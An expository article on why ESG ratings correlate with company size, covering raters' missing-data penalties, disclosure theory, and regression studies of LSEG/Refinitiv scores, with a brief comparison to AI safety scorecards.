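# Why ESG ratings track firm size, and what this implies for AI safety scorecards

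## How ESG ratings and AI safety scorecards are built

An ESG rating is a score for a company's environmental, social and governance conduct or risk, such as how much it pollutes, how it treats its workers and how independent its board is. Commercial raters build these scores from dozens or hundreds of items and sell them mainly to investors. Larger companies tend to get better scores. *Introducing the LSEG ESG Scores*, by Dodsworth, Schlich and colleagues at the London Stock Exchange Group (LSEG), a commercial rater, compares 2,620 large and mid-sized companies. It finds a correlation of about 0.4 between company size and LSEG's newest score, where 0 means no relation and 1 a perfect one. The paper reports this as −0.4 because its size measure is higher for smaller companies. The correlation is the same for LSEG's two older scores.

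An investor can't tell from a grade alone why a larger company scores higher. The company may behave better because it can afford safety engineers and auditors. It may also just report more, because it can afford a department that writes sustainability reports, and raters give credit for what companies disclose. Both can be true, but if most of the pattern comes from reporting, a fund that buys highly rated companies is to some extent just buying big ones.

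Non-profits and academics now grade AI companies and models on safety, often using published policies, questionnaires and news reports, as ESG raters do. A good safety grade is open to the same doubt as a good ESG rating.

### Who makes ESG ratings and who uses them

*ESG Ratings* (Larcker, Pomorski and colleagues, 2022) describes an industry of dozens of raters, many of which entered it from another business. MSCI compiles stock-market indexes. Sustainalytics belongs to Morningstar, which rates investment funds, and ISS advises shareholders on how to vote. The names change as companies buy each other, which makes older research confusing. KLD, one of the earliest raters, became part of MSCI in 2010, and the scores that studies call Asset4 or Refinitiv are now LSEG's.

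Investors use ESG ratings to screen out companies, assemble funds and decide which managements to press. Companies use them to support their claims of good conduct, and regulators want to know whether fund managers' claims are accurate. In one survey that Larcker and colleagues cite, 88 percent of investment professionals used ratings from outside raters. Dodsworth and colleagues acknowledge that many users complain about the ratings, and attribute their continued use partly to habit and contracts, since investment mandates and fund labels now include ESG scores.

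### From company reports to a grade

ESG raters differ in the details, but LSEG's (2026) rulebook for its older score, formerly Refinitiv's, shows the usual structure. LSEG's staff collect more than 860 measures per company from annual reports, sustainability reports, websites and regulatory filings. The score uses 186 of these as indicators, which are single items such as whether the company has a water efficiency policy or how much carbon dioxide it emits. Other raters also use government datasets, or questionnaires that companies answer in private.

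LSEG then turns each indicator into a rank against peers. For environmental and social indicators the peers are companies in the same industry, and for governance they are companies incorporated in the same country. The formula is

score = (companies with a worse value + ½ × companies with the same value) ÷ companies with any value,

where the company counts itself among those with the same value. Ranking within an industry stops a bank from beating a cement maker merely by being a bank. It does nothing about size, since a small cement maker still competes with the giants of the cement business.

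LSEG adds up each company's indicator scores within ten categories, such as emissions, workforce and shareholders, and ranks the companies again on each sum. It then uses weights that differ by industry to combine the categories into three pillar scores (environmental, social and governance) and an overall score from 0 to 100, which it also reports as a letter grade from D− to A+.

Disclosure also affects the weights. For policies on matters such as human rights or data privacy, LSEG sets the weight by how many companies in the industry disclose one. It counts only large and mid-sized companies, reasoning that small ones report less. Larger companies' disclosures therefore help determine which topics count most in the scores of companies of all sizes.

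LSEG's last step is to account for controversies, which are reported incidents of alleged misconduct. It tracks 23 kinds. If a company's controversy score is lower than its ESG score, LSEG averages the two into a combined score. In LSEG's example, a water company with an ESG score of 64 and a controversy score of 25 drops to 44. Large companies get more press coverage, so LSEG discounts their incidents. Each incident counts fully for a company worth less than 2 billion, two-thirds for a mid-sized one, and one-third for a company worth 10 billion or more. This corrects for size in the larger company's favour, but whether one-third is the right discount is an empirical question that the rulebook doesn't settle. MSCI instead accounts for controversies when it scores individual issues. In one of its examples, a score of 9.0 for a company's practices loses 1.3 points for controversies and becomes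 7.7.

Some ESG raters do not base their scores on how companies rank against each other. ISS STOXX grades companies against absolute standards and separately reports how they compare with industry peers. The newer LSEG scores also apply the same indicators to every company within a theme, and use a 0 to 5 scale instead of a percentile.

### What happens when a company reports nothing

Coverage is the share of a rater's indicators for which a company has data. Small companies tend to have lower coverage, so their scores depend heavily on how the rater treats missing data.

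LSEG's worked example covers water utilities. On the indicator for an emissions policy, five of twelve companies had one and received 0.79 each. The other seven received 0. For three of those the recorded answer was "no", and for the remaining four LSEG's staff had found no data. A company that had a perfectly good policy and never published it would land with those four. (The ranking formula, applied literally, would give all seven 0.29. LSEG sets them to zero, which makes the gap wider.)

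Numeric indicators produce much the same result in a different way. Of the twelve companies shown, eleven reported carbon emissions, and the worst of them still received 0.05 for its figure. The twelfth reported nothing and received nothing toward its total, so it scored slightly lower on this indicator than the worst company that reported.

A non-disclosure penalty is a scoring rule that treats missing data as bad performance. LSEG openly uses one, and describes encouraging transparency as a principle of its method. In the same summary, it describes the scores as having "minimal company size and transparency biases", which is hard to reconcile with the penalty. LSEG's letter grades also combine performance with transparency. It defines a D as poor relative performance and an insufficient degree of transparency, and an A as excellent performance and a high degree of transparency.

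Other raters handle missing data differently. According to Larcker and colleagues, MSCI appeared in 2022 to assume that a company that did not disclose performed at its industry's average, while FTSE Russell, another LSEG business, assumed the worst. Clarity AI uses machine-learning models to estimate the missing figure from more than 300 other facts about the company. Florian Berg, a finance researcher, says in MIT Sloan's *Why ESG ratings vary so widely* that if a company does not publish how many women it has in management, raters will use some other number, which may not match what the company does.

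None of these ways to score missing information is obviously right. If raters assume the average, a company hiding poor performance scores too high. Assuming the worst gives too low a score to companies that behave well but have nobody to write it up, which is more likely at small companies.

A company's size can also determine which framework a rater uses. Sustainalytics has a shorter framework of 20 to 30 management indicators, which it applies mainly to companies with small market values, according to its *Information Center for Issuers*. The shorter list might well be fairer to these companies, since they can be penalised for fewer missing disclosures.

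### Risk to the company or impact on the world

Most of the big ESG ratings measure financial risk, which is how much environmental, social and governance problems could cost the company. People who are new to the field usually assume that the ratings measure the company's impact on everyone else.

MSCI (2026) describes its ratings, which run from AAA to CCC, as an opinion on how well a company manages issues that could bring it financial losses or benefits, relative to others in its industry. MSCI's chief executive conceded to *Bloomberg Businessweek*, in an interview that Larcker and colleagues quote, that ordinary investors have no idea of this. Sustainalytics also rates risk, but on its scale higher scores are worse. *Managing ESG Ratings Disagreement in Sustainable Portfolio Selection* (Cesarone, Martino and colleagues, 2023) explains that 0 means the company has fully managed its risks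 and 100 means the most unmanaged risk, so anyone comparing raters has to reverse this scale first. EcoVadis (2026), by contrast, states that its IQ Plus rating aims to assess a company's impact on sustainability issues.

Bloomberg's ESG Disclosure Score, which people easily mistake for either of the two products above, measures only how much a company publishes, according to Cesarone and colleagues. A company that reports terrible figures in full can score 100. A finding that larger companies score higher is therefore evidence about how much they report, not how they behave.

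Whether a rating measures risk or impact changes what a correlation with firm size would mean. A large oil producer can do far more damage than a small one and still manage its own legal and financial exposure better, so a risk rating could correctly favour it. The LSEG data show a similar gap between score and impact. The carbon-intensive sectors (energy, utilities and basic materials) have higher environmental scores than most other sectors, which Dodsworth and colleagues attribute to regulatory scrutiny, investor pressure and long experience of reporting.

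Dodsworth and colleagues report that ESG ratings meant to measure risk and those that also cover impact show no systematic difference in the themes or indicators they use. If that is right, a rater can change what it says it measures without changing the score much. European Union rules now require raters to state which of the two a product covers.

### Scorecards for AI companies and AI models

A lab scorecard grades AI companies on their safety practices or their transparency. In the Future of Life Institute's *AI Safety Index* (2026), seven outside experts give nine companies letter grades, using evidence on 37 indicators from public documents and a company survey. SaferAI, a French non-profit, rates how well companies manage risk, and the website AI Lab Watch scored what they do to prevent extreme harm. The Foundation Model Transparency Index, led by researchers at Stanford, scores what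 developers disclose, so it is the most similar to Bloomberg's disclosure score. The evidence resembles what ESG raters use, but the scoring methods differ. The Future of Life Institute's experts choose their own weights and grade against absolute standards, while LSEG applies a fixed formula and ranks thousands of companies against each other.

A model scorecard grades AI models on safety tests. The tester sends a model a fixed set of prompts, such as requests for help with a crime, and counts how often it responds badly. HELM Safety, from Stanford, compares models across several such tests, and AILuminate, from the industry consortium MLCommons, turns the results into grades. A company gains little by writing more reports, since the tester needs only access to the model. A problem similar to the one with firm size remains, because a more capable model may do better on these tests for reasons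 that have little to do with safety.

### Measuring size, and separating an effect from a bias

Studies of ESG ratings measure a company's size by its number of employees, total assets, revenue or market value (the total price of its shares). The choice of measure can change which companies count as large, since a bank may have far more assets than a supermarket chain but far fewer employees. Market value also reflects investors' expectations, which may depend partly on their opinion of the company's ESG record, so a link between rating and market value can run in either direction.

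Researchers nearly always take the logarithm of whichever size measure they choose. There are a few giant companies and many small ones, and the giants would dominate any calculation that used raw numbers. On a logarithmic scale, equal ratios are equal distances, so the hundredfold gap between 10 and 1,000 employees is the same length as the hundredfold gap between 1,000 and 100,000. The scale also fits the plausible guess that a thousand extra employees change a company of 500 far more than a company of 200,000.

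A correlation measures how closely two quantities follow a straight line, from −1 to 1. A regression slope measures the average difference in score associated with one more unit of size, often among companies in the same industry or country. Neither shows causation. If the slope were 6 points per tenfold increase in employees, a company with 10,000 employees would score 6 points higher on average than one with 1,000. Most studies use the natural logarithm of size, so multiplying their reported slope by 0.69 gives the average difference in score associated with a doubling in size.

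LSEG's correlation of 0.4 means that a linear relationship with company size accounts for about 16 percent (0.4 squared) of the variation in scores, so many large companies could still have poor scores. The sample contained no small companies, though, and a narrow range of sizes usually weakens a correlation, so the figure for companies in general may be higher. Dodsworth and colleagues found correlations of 0.4 to 0.6 in healthcare, technology and everyday consumer goods.

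The size effect is the observed association between a company's size and its score, whatever the cause. Size bias is the part of it that better conduct does not explain. A simple model makes the difference exact. Suppose that

score = a × conduct + b × disclosure + everything else.

Then the slope of the score on size splits in the same way:

size effect = a × (slope of conduct on size) + b × (slope of disclosure on size) + (slope of everything else on size).

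The relationship between firm size and ESG scores combines any better conduct by larger firms with size bias. A regression of scores on size estimates only the total. To separate the two, a researcher needs a measure of conduct that doesn't come from the company's own reports, and few such measures exist. Someone who regards openness as good conduct in itself could defensibly count part of the size bias as conduct, but would still not know whether a published safety policy changes anything on the factory floor.

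An ESG score can be produced without examining what a company does. MSCI (2025) rates roughly 12,000 companies from detailed data and offers "indicative" scores for close to 100 million more entities, for which it may know only the sector, country and revenue. It estimates the indicative scores with a statistical model of how scores vary with those three facts among the rated companies. If larger rated companies score higher, the model will tend to give larger unrated companies higher scores too. MSCI warns that a company's actual management of its risks may be significantly better or worse than its indicative score suggests.

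Size bias can also count against large companies. Under the newer LSEG scores, a company cannot score above 3 out of 5 for health and safety if anyone has died in its operations in the past two years, or if it does not disclose deaths. An employer with 200,000 workers is far more likely to have had a death than an equally careful one with 200. The smaller employer faces the same limit, however, if it has had no deaths but has never disclosed that.

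## Theory: why a larger firm might score higher

Theories of why larger firms score higher differ over how much of the pattern comes from conduct and how much from disclosure. In the previous section's model, score = a × conduct + b × disclosure + everything else.

Suppose that each tenfold increase in size brings p more points of conduct and d more points of disclosure, and that everything else is noise unrelated to size. Then

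slope of score on size = ap + bd.

If disclosure and conduct vary separately, only bd is size bias, but many combinations of p and d give the same slope. If a and b are both 0.5, for example, a slope of 6 points could mean that larger firms behave 10 points better and disclose 2 points more, that they behave no better and disclose 12 points more, or that they behave 4 points worse and disclose 16 points more. A bigger sample would give a more precise slope but would not reduce the uncertainty about how it splits between conduct and disclosure.

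Comparing firms of different sizes that disclose equally solves this problem only if, among firms of the same size, those that disclose more don't behave any better. They probably do behave better. In that case, holding disclosure constant also removes some of the real difference in conduct, and large firms get too little credit. The theories are useful here because they differ about p and d and also predict things other than the slope.

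### Spare resources and public pressure

In *Theory and Empirical Evidence on the Accuracy of ESG Metrics*, Funken (2022) draws on management research for two reasons why larger firms might behave better. They have more resources to spend on environmental and social programmes, and they are more visible, so customers, campaigners and regulators put more pressure on them. The two work together, since pressure gives firms a reason to spend the money they can spare. In the model, this means that p is positive.

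The argument about resources is weaker than it sounds. Heubeck and Ahrens (2024) write that the direct role of slack resources (money and staff beyond what a firm currently needs) in ESG performance "remains poorly understood". Managers can spend spare money on dividends or an acquisition instead of ESG. Size is also a poor measure of slack, since a large airline may have none in a bad year and a small software company may have plenty. If slack drives ESG performance, a profitable small firm should often outperform a struggling large one, and a firm's conduct should get worse when money runs short.

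If larger firms instead behave better because they face more pressure, a famous food brand should behave better than an equally large and profitable maker of industrial valves that no consumer has heard of. The food brand should also do best on whatever outsiders can see, which may not be where it does the most harm.

If either account is right, larger firms should do better on outcomes that others measure, such as a regulator's readings of pollution per tonne of output. Doing better only on items they report themselves would be weak evidence for either account.

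### Legitimacy and the cost of reporting

Funken summarises a 2020 study by Drempetic, Klein and Zwergel of the ESG scores now owned by LSEG. They explain the size effect mainly by disclosure. In their account, firms publish sustainability information because they need legitimacy, meaning society's acceptance that what they do is proper. A large firm is visible to more people and has more to lose without that acceptance, so it publishes more. Raters then give it credit for how much it publishes as well as for what the information shows.

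Legitimacy theory doesn't settle the split between ap and bd, though, because a firm can win acceptance either by cutting its emissions or by publishing an attractive report about them. It becomes a theory of size bias only if we add the claim that publishing is cheaper. The theory does imply that a firm's motive is the same whichever rater is assessing it. If the size effect is strong at one rater and weak at another for the same firms, the difference must therefore come from what the raters collect and how they score it.

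A simpler reason for d to be positive is that much of the cost of reporting is fixed. Someone has to learn what the raters ask for, collect the figures, have them checked and write them up, and this takes much less than a hundred times the work at a firm a hundred times the size. Suppose it costs each firm $300,000 a year. That is 0.003 percent of revenue for a firm with revenue of $10 billion, but 1 percent for a firm with revenue of $30 million. The smaller firm might sensibly decide not to report, however well it treats its workers.

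If larger firms score higher because reporting has a fixed cost, the size effect should be strong among small firms and weak among very large ones, since getting bigger changes little once the cost is trivial. The effect should also be smaller where the law makes every firm report, and where raters use data that firms don't have to supply.

### Talking and doing

Large firms could also disclose more while behaving no better, or worse. *Walking and Talking Corporate Social Responsibility*, by Wickert, Scherer and Spence, separates "talk" (documentation and image-making) from "walk" (putting policies and procedures into practice) and relates both to firm size through their costs. For a multinational, a report is cheap relative to its size, but changing how dozens of subsidiaries work is slow and expensive. The owner of a firm with 40 employees can change a safety procedure by talking to them,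 and may never write it down.

On this view, large firms report more than they put into practice, while small firms may underreport what they do. Like the fixed-cost argument, this implies that d is positive, but it also suggests that p may be zero or negative.

*Organizing Corporate Social Responsibility in Small and Large Firms* (Baumann-Pauly, Wickert and colleagues, 2013) compares multinationals with small and medium-sized firms in Switzerland. It concludes that the smaller firms are not necessarily less advanced in organising social responsibility, and that some features of small organisations make it easier to put into practice. This was a qualitative study in one rich country, and good procedures don't necessarily mean fewer injuries. It shows that p need not be positive, but it doesn't show that p is usually zero.

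### Visibility and controversies

Visibility can also lower a large firm's score. Funken expects recorded controversies to rise with size because the press pays more attention to large firms. A firm with more factories also has more places where something can go wrong, so incident counts can rise with size even when all factories are run with equal care and press coverage is equally thorough.

To include this, suppose that a rater deducts g points per recorded controversy, and that a tenfold increase in size brings v more of them at the same standard of conduct. The slope becomes

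ap + bd − gv,

and the size bias is bd − gv. The two biases can cancel. If disclosure adds 5 points per tenfold increase in size and controversies remove 5, a rater's scores will show no size bias on average and still be wrong about many individual firms. A quiet large firm that publishes a lot will score too high, and a small one that publishes little will score too low.

Correcting only one of two opposing size biases can increase the total bias. LSEG counts a large company's controversies at one-third weight, which may be fair taken alone. But if its scores also favour large companies through disclosure, the discount reduces a penalty that was partly offsetting that advantage.

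### Three ways to score a blank

The size of b depends mostly on what the rater does when a company reports nothing on an indicator. For example, a large firm, Alder, and a small one, Birch, might each meet 16 of a rater's 20 indicators, so each deserves 80 percent. Alder reports on all 20, while Birch reports on only 10, of which it meets 8.

If the rater counts missing items as zero, Alder scores 80 and Birch scores 40 (8 out of 20). If the rater ignores missing items, Birch gets 8 out of 10 and both firms score 80. If the rater fills the gaps with a sector average of 50 percent, Birch gets 8 plus 5 out of 20, or 65. The firms' conduct is identical, so the 40-point gap under the first method and the 15-point gap under the third are entirely bias.

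Birch can exploit the rule of ignoring gaps, which otherwise looks like the best rule, by choosing which items to report. Suppose Birch again reports on 10 items, but picks 10 that it meets. Suppose also that a third firm, Cedar, meets only 10 of the 20 items and reports on just those.

| | Alder, reports all 20 | Birch, reports 10 and meets 8 of them | Birch, reports only 10 that it meets | Cedar, reports the only 10 it meets |
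|---|---|---|---|---|
| Indicators actually met (%) | 80 | 80 | 80 | 50 |
| Score if missing counts as zero | 80 | 40 | 50 | 50 |
| Score if the rater ignores missing items | 80 | 80 | 100 | 100 |
| Score if the rater fills in 50% | 80 | 65 | 75 | 75 |

When the rater ignores gaps, both Birch and Cedar beat Alder, which disclosed its four failures. Filling gaps with the average rewards hiding failures less, but Cedar still gains half an indicator for each one it hides. Counting gaps as zero removes this reward, since a failure scores zero whether Cedar publishes it or not. This method also happens to give Cedar the right score, but it gives Birch 30 points too few.

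The two firms' reports look the same, so no rule that uses only the reports can score both firms correctly. The rater has to guess why the other ten items are missing, and its guess will be wrong for one of the firms.

Until April 2020, Refinitiv (now LSEG) gave a company 0.5 for an unreported yes-or-no item, as a benefit of the doubt. Funken describes how it then began giving 0. In the example, this change lowers the candid Birch's score from 65 to 40, with no change in what Birch does or reports, and widens its gap to Alder from 15 points to 40. Berg, Fabisik and Sautner (2021) compared the old and new versions of the scores for companies in the S&P 500, an index of large American firms, from 2011 to 2017. By Funken's account of their results, 87 percent of the scores were lower in the new version. Refinitiv introduced industry-specific weights at the same time, so the missing-data rule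 can't explain all of the difference. But the scores moved in the direction the example predicts, and the new rule should have strengthened the size effect if anything. Refinitiv claimed to have minimised the size bias, but *Size bias in refinitiv ESG data* (Dobrick, Klein and Zwergel, 2023) found that it was still there.

Not disclosing data can also raise a company's score. Kotsantonis and Serafeim, whom Funken cites, give the example of deaths at work. Some raters assume that a company that discloses no deaths had none, reasoning that a death would have become public. For such an indicator, b is negative, and a large firm that publishes its fatalities scores lower than a small one that has never counted them.

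### The case for treating silence as bad news

There is a respectable argument for the non-disclosure penalty. Suppose firms' true quality is spread evenly from 0 to 100, and investors can see a firm's quality only if the firm publishes it. If every firm stays silent, investors assume each is average, at 50, so any firm above 50 gains by publishing. Once those firms have published, the silent ones average 25, so the firms above 25 publish too. This continues until only the very worst firms have any reason not to publish, and investors are right to assume the worst about any firm that stays silent.

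Milgrom (1981), in *Good News and Bad News*, proves a general version. A salesman has several pieces of data about a product. He can hide any of them but can't lie, and he earns more when the buyer buys more. An equilibrium is a situation in which neither side could do better by acting differently. Milgrom shows that in every equilibrium where the buyer never ignores relevant information, the salesman reveals everything that matters.

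The salesman can always show all his data, so whatever he reports must leave the buyer with an estimate at least as high as the full data would. But a buyer who understands the salesman's motives is right on average, so if the estimates are never too low, they can't sometimes be too high. They must therefore equal what full disclosure would have produced. Milgrom describes this proof as essentially Grossman's (1981) argument in *The Informational Role of Warranties and Private Disclosure about Product Quality*.

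A rater that scores blanks as zero acts like Milgrom's buyer, who assumes anything withheld is as bad as it could be. If Milgrom's argument holds for ESG data, the penalty for blanks is accurate. Some of bd would also not be bias, since larger firms might disclose more partly because they have more good conduct to disclose.

The result rests on strong assumptions, however. Milgrom points out that the buyer must be able to check a statement like "I have reported everything I know." An ESG rater can't check this. It can see which indicators on its fixed list a company left blank, but not whether the company knew the answers. A firm that has never measured its water use has no figure to withhold. Once investors know such firms exist, a firm that measured its water use and disliked the result can leave the indicator blank and be mistaken for one of them.

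The buyer must also be able to take in all the information. Milgrom considers a buyer who can take in only some of the items, and finds an equilibrium in which the salesman shows the most favourable ones. The buyer expects this and assumes that each missing item is no better than the worst one shown, which is much milder than assuming zero. If Birch's report had room for only ten items and all ten were passes, a reader who knew about the limit would have no reason to count the other ten as failures.

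There is little evidence on what it means when a firm doesn't report ESG data. Sahin and colleagues, in a study that Funken reviews, treat Refinitiv's blanks as information that firms have "not yet reported". In one sector, 77 percent of companies had zeros because of such gaps. The sample consisted of large American and European companies, so probably not all of them were hiding something. The same researchers added a separate score for missing data and found that firms rated well on the extended score had better risk profiles. This suggests that the gaps contain some information, although the researchers chose the weights with risk in mind, which would tend to produce such a result.

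### When disclosure costs money

Verrecchia, an accounting researcher, showed in 1983 that when publishing is costly, a firm publishes only if its news is good enough to justify the cost. Investors who see nothing then can't tell whether the news is bad, or good but not good enough to publish, as Zhu explains in lecture slides on the model. Silence is still a bad sign, but it becomes a weaker one as the cost of publishing rises.

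A fixed cost turns this into a size bias. Suppose the same firms have quality spread evenly from 0 to 100, and publishing costs a firm the equivalent of c points of investors' opinion. If all firms below a threshold t stay silent, investors will estimate their average quality at t/2. A firm at the threshold does equally well either way, so t − c = t/2, which gives t = 2c.

Now suppose large firms are ten times as valuable as small ones but have the same average quality. A one-point rise in investors' opinion is worth ten times as much money to a large firm, so the same disclosure cost is equivalent to a tenth as many points. Say that c is 4 for large firms and 40 for small ones. Large firms then stay silent if their quality is below 8, and small firms if theirs is below 80. The average quality of silent firms is 4 among large firms and 40 among small ones.

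A rater that gives every silent firm zero therefore scores the large ones almost correctly and the small ones 40 points too low. Average scores are about 50 for large firms and 18 for small firms, a gap of 32 points even though their conduct does not differ.

Defenders of the penalty could reply that this assumes investors correct for it when they read the score. If investors don't, they value a small firm that stays silent at zero instead of 40, and it will publish whenever its quality is above 40. The share of small firms that publish then rises from 20 to 60 percent, and the gap in average scores falls to 8 points. So the penalty can reduce the bias it creates by getting more firms to report, which is roughly what LSEG says it wants. This is expensive for small firms, though, because reporting costs them ten times as much relative to their value as it costs large firms.

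This argument depends on the kind of disclosure cost. Zhu's slides describe the cost in Verrecchia's model as the harm from giving away proprietary information, for instance to competitors. A large firm with valuable processes could lose more from this than a small one. The size bias comes from costs that don't grow in proportion to the firm, such as setting up a system to count injuries. Naming suppliers is closer to the competitive kind of cost, so the bias there could be small or even favor smaller firms.

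In the calculation, silent firms are worse than firms of the same size that publish. The error comes from treating silence as if it meant the same thing at small and large firms. A rater could avoid this by giving each silent firm the average for silent firms of its size, 4 for large firms and 40 for small ones. Large and small firms would then have the same average score. But to learn those averages, the rater would have to find out what some silent firms actually do, and it would still give 40 to a small firm that deserved 5.

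## Regressions of ESG scores on firm size

Most published estimates of the size effect come from LSEG's database, which older studies call ASSET4 or Refinitiv. By June 2021, more than 1,500 academic articles had used or mentioned it, according to *Is History Repeating Itself?* (Berg, Fabisik and Sautner, 2021). So the common finding that larger companies score higher may reflect one rater's formula, which has changed more than once.

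### From ASSET4 to Refinitiv

In *The Influence of Firm Size on the ESG Score*, Drempetic, Klein and Zwergel (2020) found that companies with higher ASSET4 scores tended to be larger, to have more resources for providing ESG data, and to have more of that data available. All three associations were statistically significant, meaning that chance alone would rarely produce ones so strong. The analysis covered the 157 environmental, social and governance indicators that ASSET4 still used.

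They used two kinds of model. A linear mixed model is a regression for data in which the same companies appear year after year. It gives each company its own baseline, because ten years of scores from one company are not ten independent pieces of evidence. A structural equation model estimates several regressions together, so that one variable can act through another. For example, size might increase the amount of available data, which might then raise the score.

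The result for reporting resources is the most interesting of the three, because a company's ability to supply data differs from its ability to pollute less. If ESG scores measured only conduct, it's not obvious why reporting resources should matter. But a company that can afford a sustainability department may also behave better because of it, so the result favours the disclosure explanation without proving it.

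Klein and Zwergel later repeated the analysis with Dobrick, using Refinitiv's scores, and found that the size effect remained after Refinitiv said it had minimised the bias. According to *Size Bias in Refinitiv Datasets*, a summary of their paper by the asset manager Mirova, one more unit of size went with 5.8 more points on the overall score, compared with 3.5 in 2019. The slope for environmental scores was 6.7, up from 4. The slopes for social and governance scores, which had no earlier estimates, were 6.3 and 3.7. Dobrick and colleagues measured size by employees, total assets, market value and revenue, so the result doesn't depend on an unusual choice of measure.

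If size is measured as a natural logarithm, as is usual, a slope of 5.8 means that a company twice as large scores about 4 points higher, and one ten times as large scores about 13 points higher.

The slope could have risen without any company changing what it did or published, so the increase does not show that the bias grew by two-thirds. The 2019 figures presumably come from Drempetic and colleagues, whose paper first appeared online that year and used a different score. Thomson Reuters, which owned the database at the time, replaced ASSET4's equally weighted rating with a new one in 2017, and Berg and colleagues put the correlation between the two at 0.82. Refinitiv changed its rule for missing data in 2020.

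### Ten times the assets, 11 more points

Funken ran the largest of these regressions, on Refinitiv's entire database as it stood in April 2022. It covered 11,792 companies in 89 countries from 2002 to 2021, and more than a third of the companies were American. The unit is the firm-year, meaning one company in one year, and 83,820 firm-years had an overall score. Funken measured size as the natural logarithm of total assets in millions of dollars. The simplest model is

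score = 8.988 × ln(assets) − 0.228 × ln(assets)² + year effect + error.

The year effect gives each calendar year its own average, so that a general rise in scores isn't mistaken for an effect of size. The squared term lets the line curve, and its coefficient is negative, so the line gets flatter as companies get larger.

The coefficients imply that a company with $30 billion in assets scores about 11 points higher on average than one with $3 billion. In millions of dollars, their assets are 30,000 and 3,000, which have logarithms of 10.31 and 8.01. The first term gives the larger company 8.988 × 2.30 = 20.7 more points, and the second takes away 0.228 × (106.3 − 64.1) = 9.6. The standard deviation of the scores, roughly the typical distance from the average of 41, is about 20, so the gap is a little over half a standard deviation.

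Because the line flattens, a tenfold increase in assets adds more points among smaller companies. Going from $300 million to $3 billion adds 13.5 points, and going from $30 billion to $300 billion adds 8.7. A fixed cost of reporting would produce this pattern, but the line flattens too slowly for fixed costs to be the whole explanation. A reporting budget of a few hundred thousand dollars is already trivial for a company with $30 billion in assets, so fixed costs alone would add far fewer than 8.7 points above that size.

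In this model, size and calendar year together account for 22 percent of the variation in scores (R² = 0.22). That is close to the 16 percent implied by the correlation of 0.4 that Dodsworth and colleagues found for LSEG's newest score. In both cases, most of the variation is between companies of similar size.

Funken also compared companies only with others in the same industry. This widens the estimated gap between the $3 billion company and the $30 billion company from 11 points to 14, or to 15 if the comparison is also within countries. Funken concluded that the relationship weakens, and the first coefficient does fall, from 8.988 to 8.219. But the gap also depends on the coefficient on the squared term, which shrinks by half, from −0.228 to −0.115. Banks are a likely reason the gap widens, since a pooled comparison sets their huge balance sheets beside those of manufacturers and partly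 hides the relationship between size and score.

The R² rises to 0.37 when the model includes size, industry, country and year. The index provider FTSE Russell similarly found that size, business activity and country explain almost half of the information in ESG ratings, as Investment News NZ's *Data bias* reports. An investor could therefore predict a good part of a company's rating without knowing anything about its environmental or social record.

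### Zeros in three-quarters of the scores

Refinitiv's category scores are percentile ranks, so they should spread evenly between 0 and 100. Funken found that they do in only four of the ten categories (community, workforce, management and shareholders). In the other six, scores cluster at the bottom. Exactly zero is the score for 59 percent of firms in environmental innovation and 55 percent in human rights.

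These zeros come from Refinitiv's non-disclosure penalty, which can apply to a whole category as well as to a single item. For example, a company that has published nothing usable on human rights gets zero for that category. By Funken's count, the penalty affects at least 75.1 percent of overall scores. The true share is probably higher, because a category missing only some items also loses points without scoring exactly zero.

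The 75.1 percent is a share of scores, though, and doesn't measure how many points companies lose because of the zeros. Some zeros may also be deserved, since a company that really has no policy gets one too.

Companies that report also gain from the zeros given to those that don't, because a percentile rank depends on who else is in the ranking. If 100 companies all report, the one in the middle scores about 50. If the rater then adds 100 smaller companies that publish nothing, the new companies score zero and rank below the original 100, so the company that scored 50 rises to about 75 without changing anything. A regression of these scores on size would show a steep slope, and much of it would come from the expanded coverage.

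When Refinitiv extended its American coverage from the Russell 1000 share index to the broader Russell 3000, the added companies had lower scores, and the scores of companies already in the database changed mechanically. *Do Firms Care About ESG Ratings?* (Kiesel and Schnitzler, 2024) describes this finding by Choi and colleagues. It also cites Benuzzi and colleagues, who attribute less than 45 percent of the variation in Refinitiv's pillar scores to a company's own ESG performance. Wider coverage may be one reason the slope rose from 3.5 to 5.8.

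If zeros for missing data contribute to the size effect, the effect should be largest in the pillars where zeros are most common. The table repeats the comparison of firms with $3 billion and $30 billion in assets for each pillar, using the coefficients from Funken's simplest model.

| Score | Extra points at $30 billion | Gap in standard deviations | R² | Scores affected by zeros |
|---|---|---|---|---|
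| Overall | 11.1 | 0.54 | 0.22 | 75.1% |
| Environmental | 16.8 | 0.59 | 0.25 | 63.6% |
| Social | 10.8 | 0.47 | 0.16 | 58.5% |
| Governance | 7.5 | 0.33 | 0.09 | 38.0% |

As expected, the pillar with the most zeros (environmental) has the largest size effect, and the pillar with the fewest (governance) has the smallest. Funken points out that accounting rules already require most companies to publish basic governance facts, so small companies have less opportunity to omit them.

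However, three pillars are few data points, and companies' actual conduct could produce the same order. Filters and cleaner machinery are expensive, so large companies may have an advantage on the environment, while a small company can appoint an independent director about as easily as a large one.

### The 2020 rule change

In April 2020, Refinitiv began giving companies zero instead of half marks for unreported items. To measure the effect, Kiesel and Schnitzler compared scores for the same firm-years downloaded in February and September of that year. Scores fell for 86 percent of companies. Across all companies, scores fell by 7.8 points on average. The largest drop was about 25 points, and a few companies gained as much as 10. Kiesel and Schnitzler judge that Refinitiv's other changes at the time, to its industry weights and its handling of company size, don't explain why most companies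 lost points.

The companies that lost the most points mostly reported little. Only 40 percent of those that lost more than 10 points had published a sustainability report. Companies with high carbon emissions tended to gain points. Kiesel and Schnitzler suggest that heavy emitters already emphasize ESG reporting more.

Berg and colleagues compared two versions of the scores for 2011 to 2017, downloaded in September 2018 and September 2020. The median overall score was 18 percent lower in the later version. Environmental scores fell by 44 percent, social scores by 16 percent and governance scores by 7 percent, the same order as in the table.

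This is better evidence than another regression because, by 2018, the companies' conduct in those years was over and they had published nearly everything they would about it. Almost all of the difference must therefore come from Refinitiv's rules or its corrections to the data. It shows directly that the treatment of missing data changes environmental scores a lot and governance scores very little. It doesn't show how much of the size effect comes from the rule, because that depends on how much more small companies' scores fell than large companies' scores.

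Refinitiv also rewrote its old scores under the new method. Only 70 percent of the firm-years in the top tenth under one version were also in the top tenth under the other. Two researchers studying the same companies in the same years can therefore get different size effects if they downloaded the data at different times. Funken's data also can't show how the slope changed in 2020, because by April 2022 even the scores for the early 2000s followed the new method.

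Berg and colleagues downloaded the data again on February 9 and March 23, 2021. Between those dates, Refinitiv changed 86 percent of the historical scores, although only 6 percent of companies had a change in any underlying item. Refinitiv had assured users in March 2020 that scores became final after three years, then extended the period to five in February 2021. Scores from the five most recent years can still change without any announcement, according to *The pitfalls of (non-definitive) Environmental, Social, and Governance scoring methodology*.

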